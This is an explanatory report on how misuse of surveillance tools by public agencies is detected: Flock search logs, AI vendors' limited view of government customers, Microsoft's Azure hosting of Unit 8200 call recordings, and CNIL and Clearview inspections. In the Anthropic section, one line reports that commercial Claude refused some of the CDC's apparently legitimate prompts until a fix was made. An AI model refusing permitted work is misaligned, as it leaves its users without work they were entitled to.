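Some agencies refuse to release any logs. The city of Sedro-Woolley told the University of Washington researchers that it had never run the reports, "therefore no records exist". Five other cities, including Kent and Tukwila, argued that network logs were not public records if their staff had not reviewed them. The researchers appealed.

According to *How to Request Audit Logs* from Have I Been Flocked?, Flock's guide to records requests advises agencies to consider redacting license plates, search reasons and case numbers, and to negotiate a shorter period.

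These refusals may not keep the searches secret, because other departments' logs can also record them. Kent's police ran searches marked "HSI assist" in January and July 2025, and copies of the entries appeared in logs from Auburn, Renton and several other places. An agency that wanted to keep a search secret would have to persuade every department whose cameras it had searched to withhold its log too.

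### Consequences for cities and officers

Cities have mostly responded by cutting off access or leaving Flock. Santa Cruz voted in January 2026 to end its contract, and EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) reported that "scores of towns" had cancelled or suspended theirs. San Francisco kept its cameras and tightened its rules in October.

California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 for violating SB 34 by continuing to share license plate data with other states. The case was still pending in August 2026, when the grand jury reported that El Cajon was the only California agency still sharing its network outside the state.

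Officers have lost their jobs over Flock searches, but mostly for misusing the system for private purposes. Albany, Georgia, fired five officers in July 2026, and police arrested them. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony counts after he allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Van Pelt writes in *Sunlight for the Surveillers* that members of the public in Joplin, Missouri, found signs of stalking in published logs after the department had missed them for 14 months.

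There are no comparable reports of punishment for the officers who ran the immigration searches in Yakima County or for the analysts in the San Francisco case. Stalking is plainly personal misconduct, but an officer who helps a federal agency may be following department custom, and disciplining that officer would mean the department admitting that the custom exists.

### Why face searches seldom come out this way

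When a detective uploads a face to Clearview, normally only the vendor and the detective's own department have a record of the search, because it doesn't involve any other department's cameras. If the department withholds its log, an outsider can only ask the vendor.

The number of copies makes an enormous difference. Suppose that each agency has a one in a thousand chance of releasing its log, independently of the others. A face search recorded in one agency's log would then have a 0.1% chance of becoming public. A plate search across 89 networks, like those in Yakima County, would have a chance of about 8.5%. For Houston's search across 5,888 networks, the chance that at least one copy comes out is almost certain:

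1 − 0.999^5888 ≈ 99.7%

Agencies in states with strong records laws are more likely to release logs, and a single court ruling could close many agencies' logs at once. The chance that a search confined to one secretive state becomes public is therefore probably lower than it would be if agencies' releases were independent. Publication also doesn't help much if the reason recorded for a search is "INV". Still, Have I Been Flocked? has gathered records of 243 million searches, while outsiders have obtained hardly any logs of face searches.

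However, the copies share a weakness because Flock generates all of them, which is how it could remove officers' names from every network log with one update. *Data update* (Have I Been Flocked?, 2026) reports that when San Jose's police exported the same 21 days of their log twice in early 2026, about 13% of the records had changed by the second export. Some of the changes came from an agency's new name, but the cause of the rest is unknown.

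## What AI vendors can see of their government customers

Flock could identify the agencies that searched its cameras because every search ran on Flock's own system. Other AI vendors may have an equally detailed log of a government customer's usage, or no log at all, depending on whose computers run the software. Some keep logs but have promised not to read them.

A vendor that monitors its customers can notice a use that left no invoice and that no senior official knows about. But the vendor usually decides for itself whether to tell anyone, and it may lose the customer if it does.

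### Four arrangements

How much a vendor sees depends mainly on how the agency gets the tool. In this table, prompts are what users type or upload, and outputs are what the model returns.

| Arrangement | Identity | Volume | Prompts | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online account | An email address and connection details; the vendor has to infer the employer | Visible | Visible | Visible |
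| Enterprise or government cloud contract with privacy commitments | The customer's name, but not always the unit or person | Visible in billing and storage records | On the vendor's machines, but it has promised not to look | On the vendor's machines, but it has promised not to look |
| Model on a classified network, run through a contractor | The contractor and, in general terms, the agency | Not directly visible, though the contractor may report some of it | Not visible | Not visible |
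| Downloaded model | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |

A cloud vendor could often read what its customers store, and the main thing stopping it is its promise not to. But a vendor has no access to a model running on a classified network. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry does on other companies' clouds.

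Anthropic sees very little of how national security customers use Claude Gov, the version of Claude it makes for them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts. The system gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and they cannot block a request. The company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare are contract terms that it has no technical means of enforcing. It also told an appeals court that it has no "kill switch" for a model the Pentagon has deployed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

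The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using that version, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix. An agency can have an innocent reason to want a version with fewer controls, even though switching to one reduces what the vendor can see.

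### Accounts linked to Chinese officials

OpenAI does not allow access to ChatGPT from China, so people there use VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. They generally have ordinary accounts, and OpenAI can read what they type. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks of users that broke its rules, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Some of the users appeared to work for the Chinese state, and OpenAI banned them under its policies on national security uses.

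OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) describes users who wrote in Chinese and worked during mainland Chinese business hours. They asked ChatGPT to translate screenshots about Uyghur rights protests in Western cities and to research foreign politicians. They also wanted sales material for a tool that would search social media for calls to protest. According to this material, the tool's findings went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in countries including Germany and the United States.

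One user asked for help with code that appeared to run this tool on Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download. OpenAI could read the code in the prompts but could not see whether anyone had run it, so it had no record of any surveillance.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) described a user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of people's journeys. Another user wanted project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client.

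Other users tried to find out who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not answer either question. OpenAI did not mention a refusal in any of these cases, perhaps because writing a proposal or searching the web looks fairly harmless by itself.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The plan included sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

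OpenAI's model refused to help plan the campaign, but the campaign went ahead. The user then revealed it by returning for help with a status report. Many of this user's other prompts were also status reports, and they described a much larger effort to harass dissidents in China and abroad.

OpenAI has not explained what first drew its attention to each account. It says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single prompts, because translating a text or fixing code can be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

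### How certain the link to the state is

Users' working hours and language can suggest their country, but they are weak evidence of who employs them. Beijing's time zone also covers Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia, and a private company in Shanghai keeps much the same hours as a police station.

OpenAI had better evidence in the Takaichi case because it could compare the prompts with public posts. The status report mentioned a rare hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found it on several platforms from late October, next to memes attacking Takaichi. Another prompt described a website as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", the exact phrase in the logo of a site that OpenAI had exposed in 2024. OpenAI had linked that site to Spamouflage, an influence operation that Meta attributes to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

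These matches make it very likely that the user knew the campaign from the inside. They are weaker evidence that the user was a police officer, because a contractor who wrote reports for the police would know the same things. OpenAI worded its attribution cautiously, linking the account to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement".

Contractors seem to take on such work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributed one group of accounts to staff at what was probably a private company with provincial government clients. Users in another group wrote about petitions and police incidents in language typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them.

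The claims in the status reports also need to be treated with caution, because officials may exaggerate when they report to their superiors. The user claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and that operatives had posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not prove or disprove every claim. Of more than 50,000 posts that the user's unit had made on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments, a figure that is easier to believe because it is less flattering.

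The exposure came about four months after the request in mid-October. OpenAI was already tracing the posts in November, so most of that time passed after it had found the account. Outsiders can check the posts, but only OpenAI can compare them with the prompts.

The user lost the account, but that may not have mattered much. The status reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that teams ran on their own machines, where OpenAI could not monitor the teams or cut off their access.

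### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A cloud vendor knows its customer's name from the contract, but it may know less about how the customer uses its services. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit also used Azure's AI services. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

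The newspaper worked with two Israeli-Palestinian outlets, including +972 Magazine, whose *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cited leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The move to Azure let the unit store the calls of millions of people, up from tens of thousands of suspects. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, while several argued that the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

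The storage began in 2022 and continued for roughly three years before the press exposed it. Microsoft had missed it in a review three months earlier. After employees protested, the company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of staff and read internal documents. In May 2025, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms.

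Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators looked at financial statements, emails and other business records, but not at anything the ministry had stored. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story. The evidence concerned the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services.

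Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft could therefore confirm parts of the story, but its own rules would have kept it from discovering the recordings by looking at them.

It is debatable how much Microsoft could have worked out from the records it did read. The leaked documents suggested that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, which The Guardian equated to about 200 million hours of audio. The same space would hold four or five million hours of high-definition video, so Microsoft could not have told from the volume alone what the files were. But one intelligence source said that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out," since executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew that the files were audio and that the army had run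 out of space for them.

Microsoft replied that it had not been aware of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands.

### The outcome of the review

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, according to The Guardian's follow-up, as excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft disabled the services seven weeks after the story, so most of the recordings may already have been gone by then.

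An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. According to the same story, carried by SecurityWeek, Microsoft would not say how it would prevent the work from being moved to one of the army's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. The story also reported that Smith had announced evidence of a breach of Microsoft's terms. Smith's message was more guarded, mentioning only evidence that supported "elements" of the reporting.

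Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in mid-2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and nobody had looked at the ministry's data. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, closer attention to employees' security clearances abroad, regular policy reviews and more guidance for staff. Employees can also report concerns anonymously through a new channel. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI.

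The summary leaves out that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after an internal investigation. His departure may matter more than some of these promises. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had examined whether the subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. If the subsidiary was not, headquarters could have told the public in good faith that it knew of no breach while staff in Israel knew of one.

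### Anthropic and the Maduro operation

On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to Scientific American, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through the data company Palantir. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cited two sources who said the military had used Claude during the raid, not only in the preparations. Axios could not establish what the model did. Albergotti (2026, *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*) reported that Claude had appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the operation, but thought it had played no meaningful part in the capture.

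The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had involved Claude. The official said the question implied disapproval because "people were shot" during the raid. In Albergotti's account, the subject came up at a regular meeting between the companies, and the Palantir executive inferred that Anthropic disapproved.

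The Palantir executive then told the Pentagon about Anthropic's question. An official told Fox News that the way Anthropic raised it had alarmed the executive. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, later said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir about the raid.

Anthropic called the account of the exchange "false" and said it had not discussed the raid with any partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the claim in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had expressed any concerns to Palantir, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

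These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic did not deny talking to Palantir, and a question about how Claude had performed in the raid could count as a technical matter, though the Palantir executive might have heard it as a complaint. Nobody has published a record of the conversation, and the government's versions all seem to depend on that one executive's impression of it.

If Anthropic did ask whether the military had used Claude, it probably had no better way to find out. A source told Axios that the company was confident the military had always followed its usage policy. But Anthropic cannot see the prompts, so its confidence must have rested largely on what Palantir and the Pentagon told it.

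The raid did not clearly break the policy's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The press reported the use after about six weeks, and Anthropic would not say whether it had happened. The Pentagon reviewed its relationship with the company and, later in February, moved to ban its products. Two courts have since disagreed about that decision.

The episode suggests that a vendor cannot easily monitor a classified customer by asking its contractor. Palantir passed the question directly to the customer, because it had its own Pentagon contracts to protect and good reason to worry that Anthropic might withdraw a component of Palantir's software.

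### Money and the choice of what to publish

In 2023, Microsoft expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to the leaked documents. That gave it a strong reason not to look closely. Shareholders complained in a proposal to Microsoft that it had acted only after persistent press coverage and an outcry from employees and the public. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that years of reports by the United Nations, the media and human rights groups had already given the company ample reason to examine its Israeli government business.

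Microsoft disabled services for a valuable customer, so money did not entirely decide the matter. It also faced pressure to do so, including staff protests and possible legal trouble in Europe. But the second review probably would not have happened without the leak and the protests.

OpenAI gave up very little by banning its Chinese users, because it does not offer its service in China. Anthropic had far more to lose in its dispute with the Pentagon. It had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, and feared that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by billions. A vendor's willingness to expose a small foreign account is therefore poor evidence that it would do the same to a large domestic customer.

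Vendors also choose what to publish. Clearview had counts of every police department's searches, but the public learned them from a leak. OpenAI described its October 2025 cases as a selection from a larger number. Its June 2026 report covered two influence campaigns. One blamed AI data centres for high electricity prices, and the other was connected to accounts that attacked OpenAI. OpenAI said hardly anyone engaged with the posts. OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits when people associate criticism of them with China, though its findings may well be accurate.

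Microsoft had promised to share Covington's factual findings. It published its own short summary instead of the law firm's report. In May 2026, before the summary appeared, EFF and four other groups had written to ask for the findings. EFF objected that people should not have to infer a connection between the investigation and the departure of Microsoft's Israeli manager.

Smith defended Microsoft on privacy grounds, arguing that customers need to be able to rely on the company not to read their files, even during an investigation. The argument is serious because hospitals and newspapers use the same cloud and would not want a supplier to open their files whenever someone accused them of something. But a supplier could ask an accused customer to let an independent expert inspect the data. Microsoft did invite the ministry to show that its use was permissible, but the company's summary does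 not mention the reply.

### Power over public functions

Governments also object that a supplier should not decide how the state uses its tools. Military officials told Albergotti that suppliers had no role in dictating how the Pentagon uses technology during operations. Planners worried that they might lose a tool in the middle of an operation. Hegseth told Amodei that no company could dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses.

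Albergotti compared Anthropic to a fighter jet maker, which might warn the air force that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but would not demand a promise that no pilot will ever exceed it. The comparison fits autonomous weapons fairly well, since Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control them. It fits mass surveillance less well, because the people at risk are citizens who had no say in the contract.

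The fear of losing a tool mid-operation also applies more to some vendors than to others. Microsoft switched off Unit 8200's services, whereas Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon has deployed it. In practice, Anthropic could only withhold the next version or decline a new contract.

Microsoft and Anthropic both deny that they want to run governments. Smith wrote that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" and that it decides what to sell as any other company does. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on US classified networks. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

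A vendor can report a suspected breach without stopping the government's use of its tool. If it told an inspector general, a public official would decide what to do, and the operation could continue in the meantime. This would answer much of the government's objection. But a vendor that can see neither prompts nor outputs would rarely have anything to report.

### Foreign agencies and the vendor's own government

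OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are all American, and none appears to have published a report accusing a US agency of secretly breaking their terms. The seven case studies in OpenAI's October 2025 report, for example, all concern Russian-speaking, Korean-speaking and Chinese-speaking users or scam centres in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

Bias is one possible explanation. OpenAI says it wants to stop "authoritarian regimes" from abusing AI, so its investigators may spend more time on China than on the US government. A vendor may also fear its own government, which can cancel its contracts and regulate it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic must have increased any such fear.

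Vendors would probably report more foreign cases than domestic ones even if they were impartial. Chinese officials have to use ordinary accounts, where OpenAI can read every prompt, whereas US agencies can buy versions whose use is much less visible to the vendor. OpenAI, Google and xAI have also agreed to give military users access without many of the usual safeguards, according to Axios, so a request that would get a Chinese officer banned might be allowed from an American one.

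Microsoft's record of detecting misuse by US government customers is also thin. As with Unit 8200, outsiders raised concerns about ICE's use of its technology. A shareholder proposal from IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice group, cites press investigations into that use.

In September 2025, Anthropic declined requests from contractors for federal law enforcement agencies because it would not allow certain uses, including surveillance of US citizens. It could refuse because the contractors asked first. The public learned of the refusal from the news site Semafor.

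The best test would be a US official secretly using an ordinary account. If a detective in a city with a ban asked ChatGPT to identify a face, OpenAI could see the prompt as easily as it saw the plan against Takaichi. But it would probably not know that the user was a detective or that the city had a ban, and it has no general duty to enforce local ordinances. Vendors look for breaches of their own terms, so a city that wants a vendor to watch for breaches of its ban would have to require this by contract, which it can do only with companies it already buys from.

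## Inspections by regulators and auditors

Public inspectors, unlike vendors, look for breaches of the law. Some work for an independent privacy regulator or audit office, and others work for the ministry that runs the police. They have a legal right to see evidence that a journalist would have to request, so they don't have to wait for a leak.

### What an inspector can demand

A 2016 EU directive requires each member state to give a regulator access to the personal data its police handle and to any other information the regulator needs. In France, that regulator is the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). Its inspectors can enter a police building, copy documents, open programs and question staff.

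If CNIL inspectors visit a unit whose video software includes facial recognition, they can check on the computer whether the function is on, find out who can switch it on, and read the log, whereas a journalist might have only an invoice. The CNIL can then order the ministry to disable the function.

When a federal agency breaks Canada's Privacy Act, the country's privacy commissioner can recommend changes but, like GAO, cannot order them. French law lets the CNIL fine companies but not the state. The CNIL also warned at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale that it could not fully meet the demands on it without more resources.

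### Where the powers stop

The EU directive does not cover national security. French law lets the government exempt some intelligence files from the CNIL's inspections, and a separate commission oversees the intelligence services' surveillance techniques. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner can inspect GCHQ, but leaves secret details out of the published reports.

In the United States, the NSA has its own inspector general, who could read the agreement that gave the agency access to Mythos. But the defence secretary may block an audit to protect vital national security interests, and must then explain the decision to Congress within seven days. The secretary, who ordered the Pentagon to treat Anthropic as a risk, could therefore stop an inquiry into whether the NSA obeyed. The Government Accountability Office can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated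 as foreign intelligence.

### BriefCam in France

BriefCam, an Israeli company owned by Canon, sells software that picks out moving people and vehicles in recorded video. Police had good reason to want it, because after Mohamed Merah's terrorist attacks in 2012, an investigator spent a year and a half watching 10,000 hours of footage.

French police first used the software in 2015, when its distributor lent a copy to a force near Paris. The gendarmerie, a military force that polices mainly rural areas and small towns, ordered its first licences in December 2017. Police could legally use such software in criminal investigations if they first declared it to the CNIL and recorded its use in the case file. They normally also needed a magistrate's permission in each case, and they could not use it for facial recognition.

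Disclose, a French investigative news outlet, exposed the police's use of BriefCam on 14 November 2023, about eight years after it began. Disclose's *The French National Police is unlawfully using an Israeli facial recognition software* relied on internal ministry documents and a source in the police. In one email from late 2020, an official wrote that the software was undeclared and that "it seems preferable not to talk about it". When Disclose asked the CNIL, the regulator could not confirm or deny that the police used BriefCam.

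The police leadership did not answer Disclose's questions. Three days after the article, the interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced an inquiry by three of the ministry's own inspectorates. The inspectorates were to check how police had used the BriefCam software and make sure nobody had used its facial recognition. The ministry has since denied buying or deploying BriefCam for facial recognition.

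The inspectorates delivered their findings in February 2024, and the ministry published them eight months later. The table compares Disclose's claims with the findings in *Usage de logiciels d’analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024).

| Disclose's claim | The inspectorates' finding |
|---|---|
| Police had used BriefCam since 2015 without declaring it | Correct; the police declared it only in December 2023 |
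| Police actively used facial recognition | Staff admitted one such search, in summer 2023 |
| They did so without oversight or a court order | Police obtained the footage through legal orders, but never asked a magistrate's permission to use the software or mentioned it in case files |
| The software could analyse live video | BriefCam sells such a version, but the police and gendarmerie had only the one for recorded video |
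| Any officer in an equipped service could request a search | Specialist units did run searches for others, but few investigators knew the software existed |
| Officials kept it quiet because it was undeclared | Users acted in good faith, and headquarters neglected the legal question |
| Police paid for renewals from a fund for fighting drugs | Most of the money came from seized criminal assets and the drug programme |

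Disclose was right that police had used undeclared software, which was enough to show that they had broken the law. Its claim about facial recognition rested on one unnamed source. Later accounts have sometimes combined the two claims and said that police used facial recognition illegally for eight years. This is impossible because BriefCam did not add the function until November 2018.

The finding of good faith is plausible for detectives whose superiors had given them the software, but less convincing for headquarters. In February 2017, the police leadership had asked the ministry's lawyers for a decree on video analysis, without naming BriefCam, and got no reply at the time. By late 2020, at least one official knew that the software was undeclared and preferred to keep quiet about it.

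### How much the single search proves

The one acknowledged search took place during the riots of summer 2023. Gendarmes loaded photos of suspects, some from a police database, into BriefCam, and the software found several of those people in street footage. Investigators concluded that they had not taken part in the violence and did not arrest them. The inspectorates called the search unlawful but stressed that it was the only one among at least 563 uses of the software.

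That count depended almost entirely on what staff told Duthe and colleagues. BriefCam deletes its log after 365 days by default, and the log never recorded which functions an officer used. Duthe and colleagues acknowledged having to rely on staff statements and documents, but were certain of the services' good faith.

The total of 563 uses is also incomplete. It includes 177 uses by the police from 2015 to 2023, but the 386 uses by the gendarmerie cover only 2022 and 2023. If the gendarmerie used the software at the same rate in the previous three years, about 580 uses are missing, all from a period when facial recognition was available on some licences.

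Staff also had a strong reason to keep quiet. La Quadrature du Net's *French National Police Use of AI-Powered Video-Surveillance Subject to Criminal Law* pointed out that collecting personal data unlawfully carries up to five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. An officer who admitted a face search to the inspectorates might have been confessing to a crime. A single admission could therefore mean that only one officer ran a search, or that ten did and nine didn't admit it.

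One of the three inspectorates, the police inspectorate, had held two BriefCam licences since early 2021, though it had not asked for them, and had put training guides for the software on its internal website. This made its inspectors poor judges of whether police should have noticed the legal problem, though it doesn't show that the inspectors hid anything.

Some evidence suggests that face searches were rare. Only 29 licences (43%) included the function, and some ran on computers that could not support it. Robbers often cover their faces, and street footage is often too poor for a match. "Actively used" is therefore probably an exaggeration, but the ministry can't show that the true number is one.

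### What the CNIL added

The day after the article appeared, the CNIL decided to inspect the ministry. It sent a questionnaire on 6 December 2023 and got the reply more than three months later. Its inspectors visited the Paris police in May 2024 and, six days later, the gendarmerie's criminal intelligence centre, which had run the face search.

The inspectors arrived too late to examine BriefCam at the gendarmerie, which had uninstalled it in March. The ministry said this was done while waiting for a clearer legal framework. Even if that was the only reason, the inspectors lost their best chance of checking the staff's account. An order in November to preserve the computers would have prevented this.

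Gendarmes told the inspectors that the function was closer to a search for similar appearances than to real facial recognition. CNIL's *Décision n° MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) rejected that argument, citing an internal document that appeared to confirm a face search. The decision dates the document to 10 January 2023, more than five months before the riots. This may be an error for January 2024, when the inspectorates were collecting evidence. If the date is correct, the document describes an earlier search and the count of one search is wrong.

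The CNIL found that the ministry had broken the law by running that search and by failing to block the function. The police leadership had sent a written reminder of the ban in February 2023, but the CNIL did not consider this enough. The gendarmerie had sent its units none. The CNIL wanted an administrator to disable the function and the software to raise an alert if anyone switched it back on.

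The CNIL also found breaches that were not in Disclose's story. The gendarmerie and the Paris police had used the state's own video analysis program, Système V, for two years before declaring it. The Paris police had still not declared two other programs, Axiom and Physical Analyzer, which extract digital evidence.

The CNIL formally reminded the ministry of its legal duties and gave it two months to declare the remaining software, assess its risks and block facial recognition.

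In June 2025, the ministry answered a parliamentary question from Bernalicis in *Utilisation par l'État et les collectivités de logiciels de surveillance*. The answer still described the police's use of BriefCam as "allegedly illegal", left out the admitted face search, and referred to the CNIL's inspection as if it were still going on, seven months after the decision.

### Face searches from police phones

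On 16 March 2026, Disclose reported that French police were using their work phones to identify people in the street. An officer photographs someone, and software from the German company Cognitec compares the face with about 9 million portraits in the TAJ, a national database of suspects and victims. In April 2025, police in Marseille photographed an 18-year-old, saw that he was in the country legally and let him go without asking for his papers, according to La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026).

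French law allows police facial recognition searches only in criminal investigations and by specially authorised officers. Using them in routine identity checks is illegal, and misusing the database can lead to a prison sentence. *Police et reconnaissance faciale*, a question from Léaument, a member of parliament, reports that the internal instruction that made the function available on phones in 2022 repeated the ban.

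If the illegal searches began that year, about four years passed before they were exposed. The gendarmes' newspaper *L'Essor de la Gendarmerie* disputes the date, according to Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*. *L'Essor* reported that the function had been available on desktop computers since 2022 but reached the phones only in 2025, and that only authorised officers can use it.

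Police ran 375,000 face searches of the database in 2019 and almost a million in 2024. Some of that growth may be lawful, and nobody has published a count of the illegal searches.

The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, told the Senate that the practice was "not legal" and that standing instructions already covered it, but he did not confirm how often police broke the rules. Bernalicis writes in *Reconnaissance faciale policière* that Nuñez had learned from the press that the CNIL was looking into the matter.

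A second Disclose report on 7 July suggested that little had changed. In *Reconnaissance faciale*, Léaument cited a video from May that appeared to show an officer running a face search in Paris. He also cited officers who had received no recent order to stop. Police had reportedly mistaken one young woman for someone else, and she spent several weeks in immigration detention.

The CNIL has opened an inspection but has not announced any findings. This inspection should be easier than the one into BriefCam because the phones search a central database, and EU law requires police systems to log when and why someone consulted them. The regulator could compare those logs with criminal case files and look for searches that match no investigation.

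### Clearview in Canada and Sweden

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police, began using Clearview in October 2019. When the federal privacy commissioner's office asked about it, the force wrongly said it was not using the software. It admitted the use in February 2020, after news broke that Clearview's client list had been stolen, and the commissioner opened an investigation the next day.

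The RCMP said it had used Clearview mainly to find and rescue sexually abused children. In a June 2021 report, the commissioner compared that account with Clearview's records of the force's searches. Only about 6% of the searches appeared to be for identifying such victims, and the force could not account for about 85%. The French inspectorates had no comparable outside record for checking what staff told them.

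Canada's privacy commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act by collecting information from a company that had gathered it illegally. The RCMP disagreed that it had to check whether its supplier obeyed the law, but agreed to improve its training and its vetting of new technology. The commissioner could not impose a penalty.

Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, opened an investigation after the press reported that police had used Clearview. The police confirmed that some employees had used it without authorisation between autumn 2019 and early March 2020, so the use came to light within about half a year. In February 2021, IMY found that the police had handled biometric data unlawfully and had not assessed the risks.

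IMY fined the police 2.5 million kronor (about 250,000 euros). It also ordered them to train staff, try to get the pictures they had uploaded deleted, and, where secrecy rules allowed, notify the people in them. The police appealed and lost.

### New York City's audits

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. The inspector general for the police must audit their compliance every year, whether or not there has been a scandal.

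The first audit, in November 2022, found that the police had largely met the law's literal requirements. But many policies used the same general wording, and some covered several technologies, so readers could not tell which products the police had. The inspector general recommended that the police provide an itemised list of their tools. Without that list, auditors who check the existing policies may miss a tool that has no policy.

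A later audit examined devices that the mayor had shown at a press conference in April 2023, including a robot dog. It concluded that the police should have published new policies for some of them instead of adding a few lines to old ones. The audit therefore exposed poor disclosure of tools that were already public knowledge.

The city council amended the act in 2025, and the NYPD revised its facial recognition policy in February 2026 to comply. The audits still cover only the police, so they could easily miss a tool that another department uses on the police's behalf, as the Fire Department did in Zuhdi Ahmed's case.

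### Whether inspectors find anything first

The BriefCam, police phone, Canadian and Swedish inspections all followed press coverage. This is partly because regulators don't have enough staff to watch every institution, and news stories help them decide where to look. Regulators also have no file to review when an agency never declares a tool. The CNIL's normal procedure began with a declaration from the police, so the CNIL had nothing about BriefCam to check for eight years.

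In 2023, three years before Disclose's story, France's police inspectorate warned that officers were "very frequently" consulting the TAJ police database during street identity checks, and that officers' phones could make this worse. The warning was about use of the database in general and did not identify the face searches. It still gave the ministry reason to check the phones, but the practice continued.

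Georgia's data protection authority opened two inspections into facial recognition at anti-government protests after a lawyers' association complained, according to Biometric Update's *Civil liberties network calls for radical transparency in police use*. A routine police audit revealed San Francisco's 299 licence-plate searches, and the Illinois audit began with a single log entry.

Routine inspections seem to work best when a log or list already exists for inspectors to examine. If the software is on a separate computer, as BriefCam was, inspectors usually need someone to tell them it exists.

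### What the sanctions changed

Sweden's fine was the toughest penalty in these cases, but it went to the state, which also funds the police, and came to less than a ten-thousandth of the force's annual budget. It may still have had some effect, since a police chief has to explain a fine in public and find the money. The orders to notify people and seek deletion did more to help those whose faces police had uploaded.

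In France, the ministry made its use of BriefCam legal mostly by filing the missing paperwork. The police declared the software on 14 December 2023, one month after the article, and the CNIL acknowledged receipt the next day. The ministry argues that this acknowledgement made the use compliant. Two of the inspectorates' three priority recommendations were to let police detectives use BriefCam again and to keep it in service until Système V could replace it.

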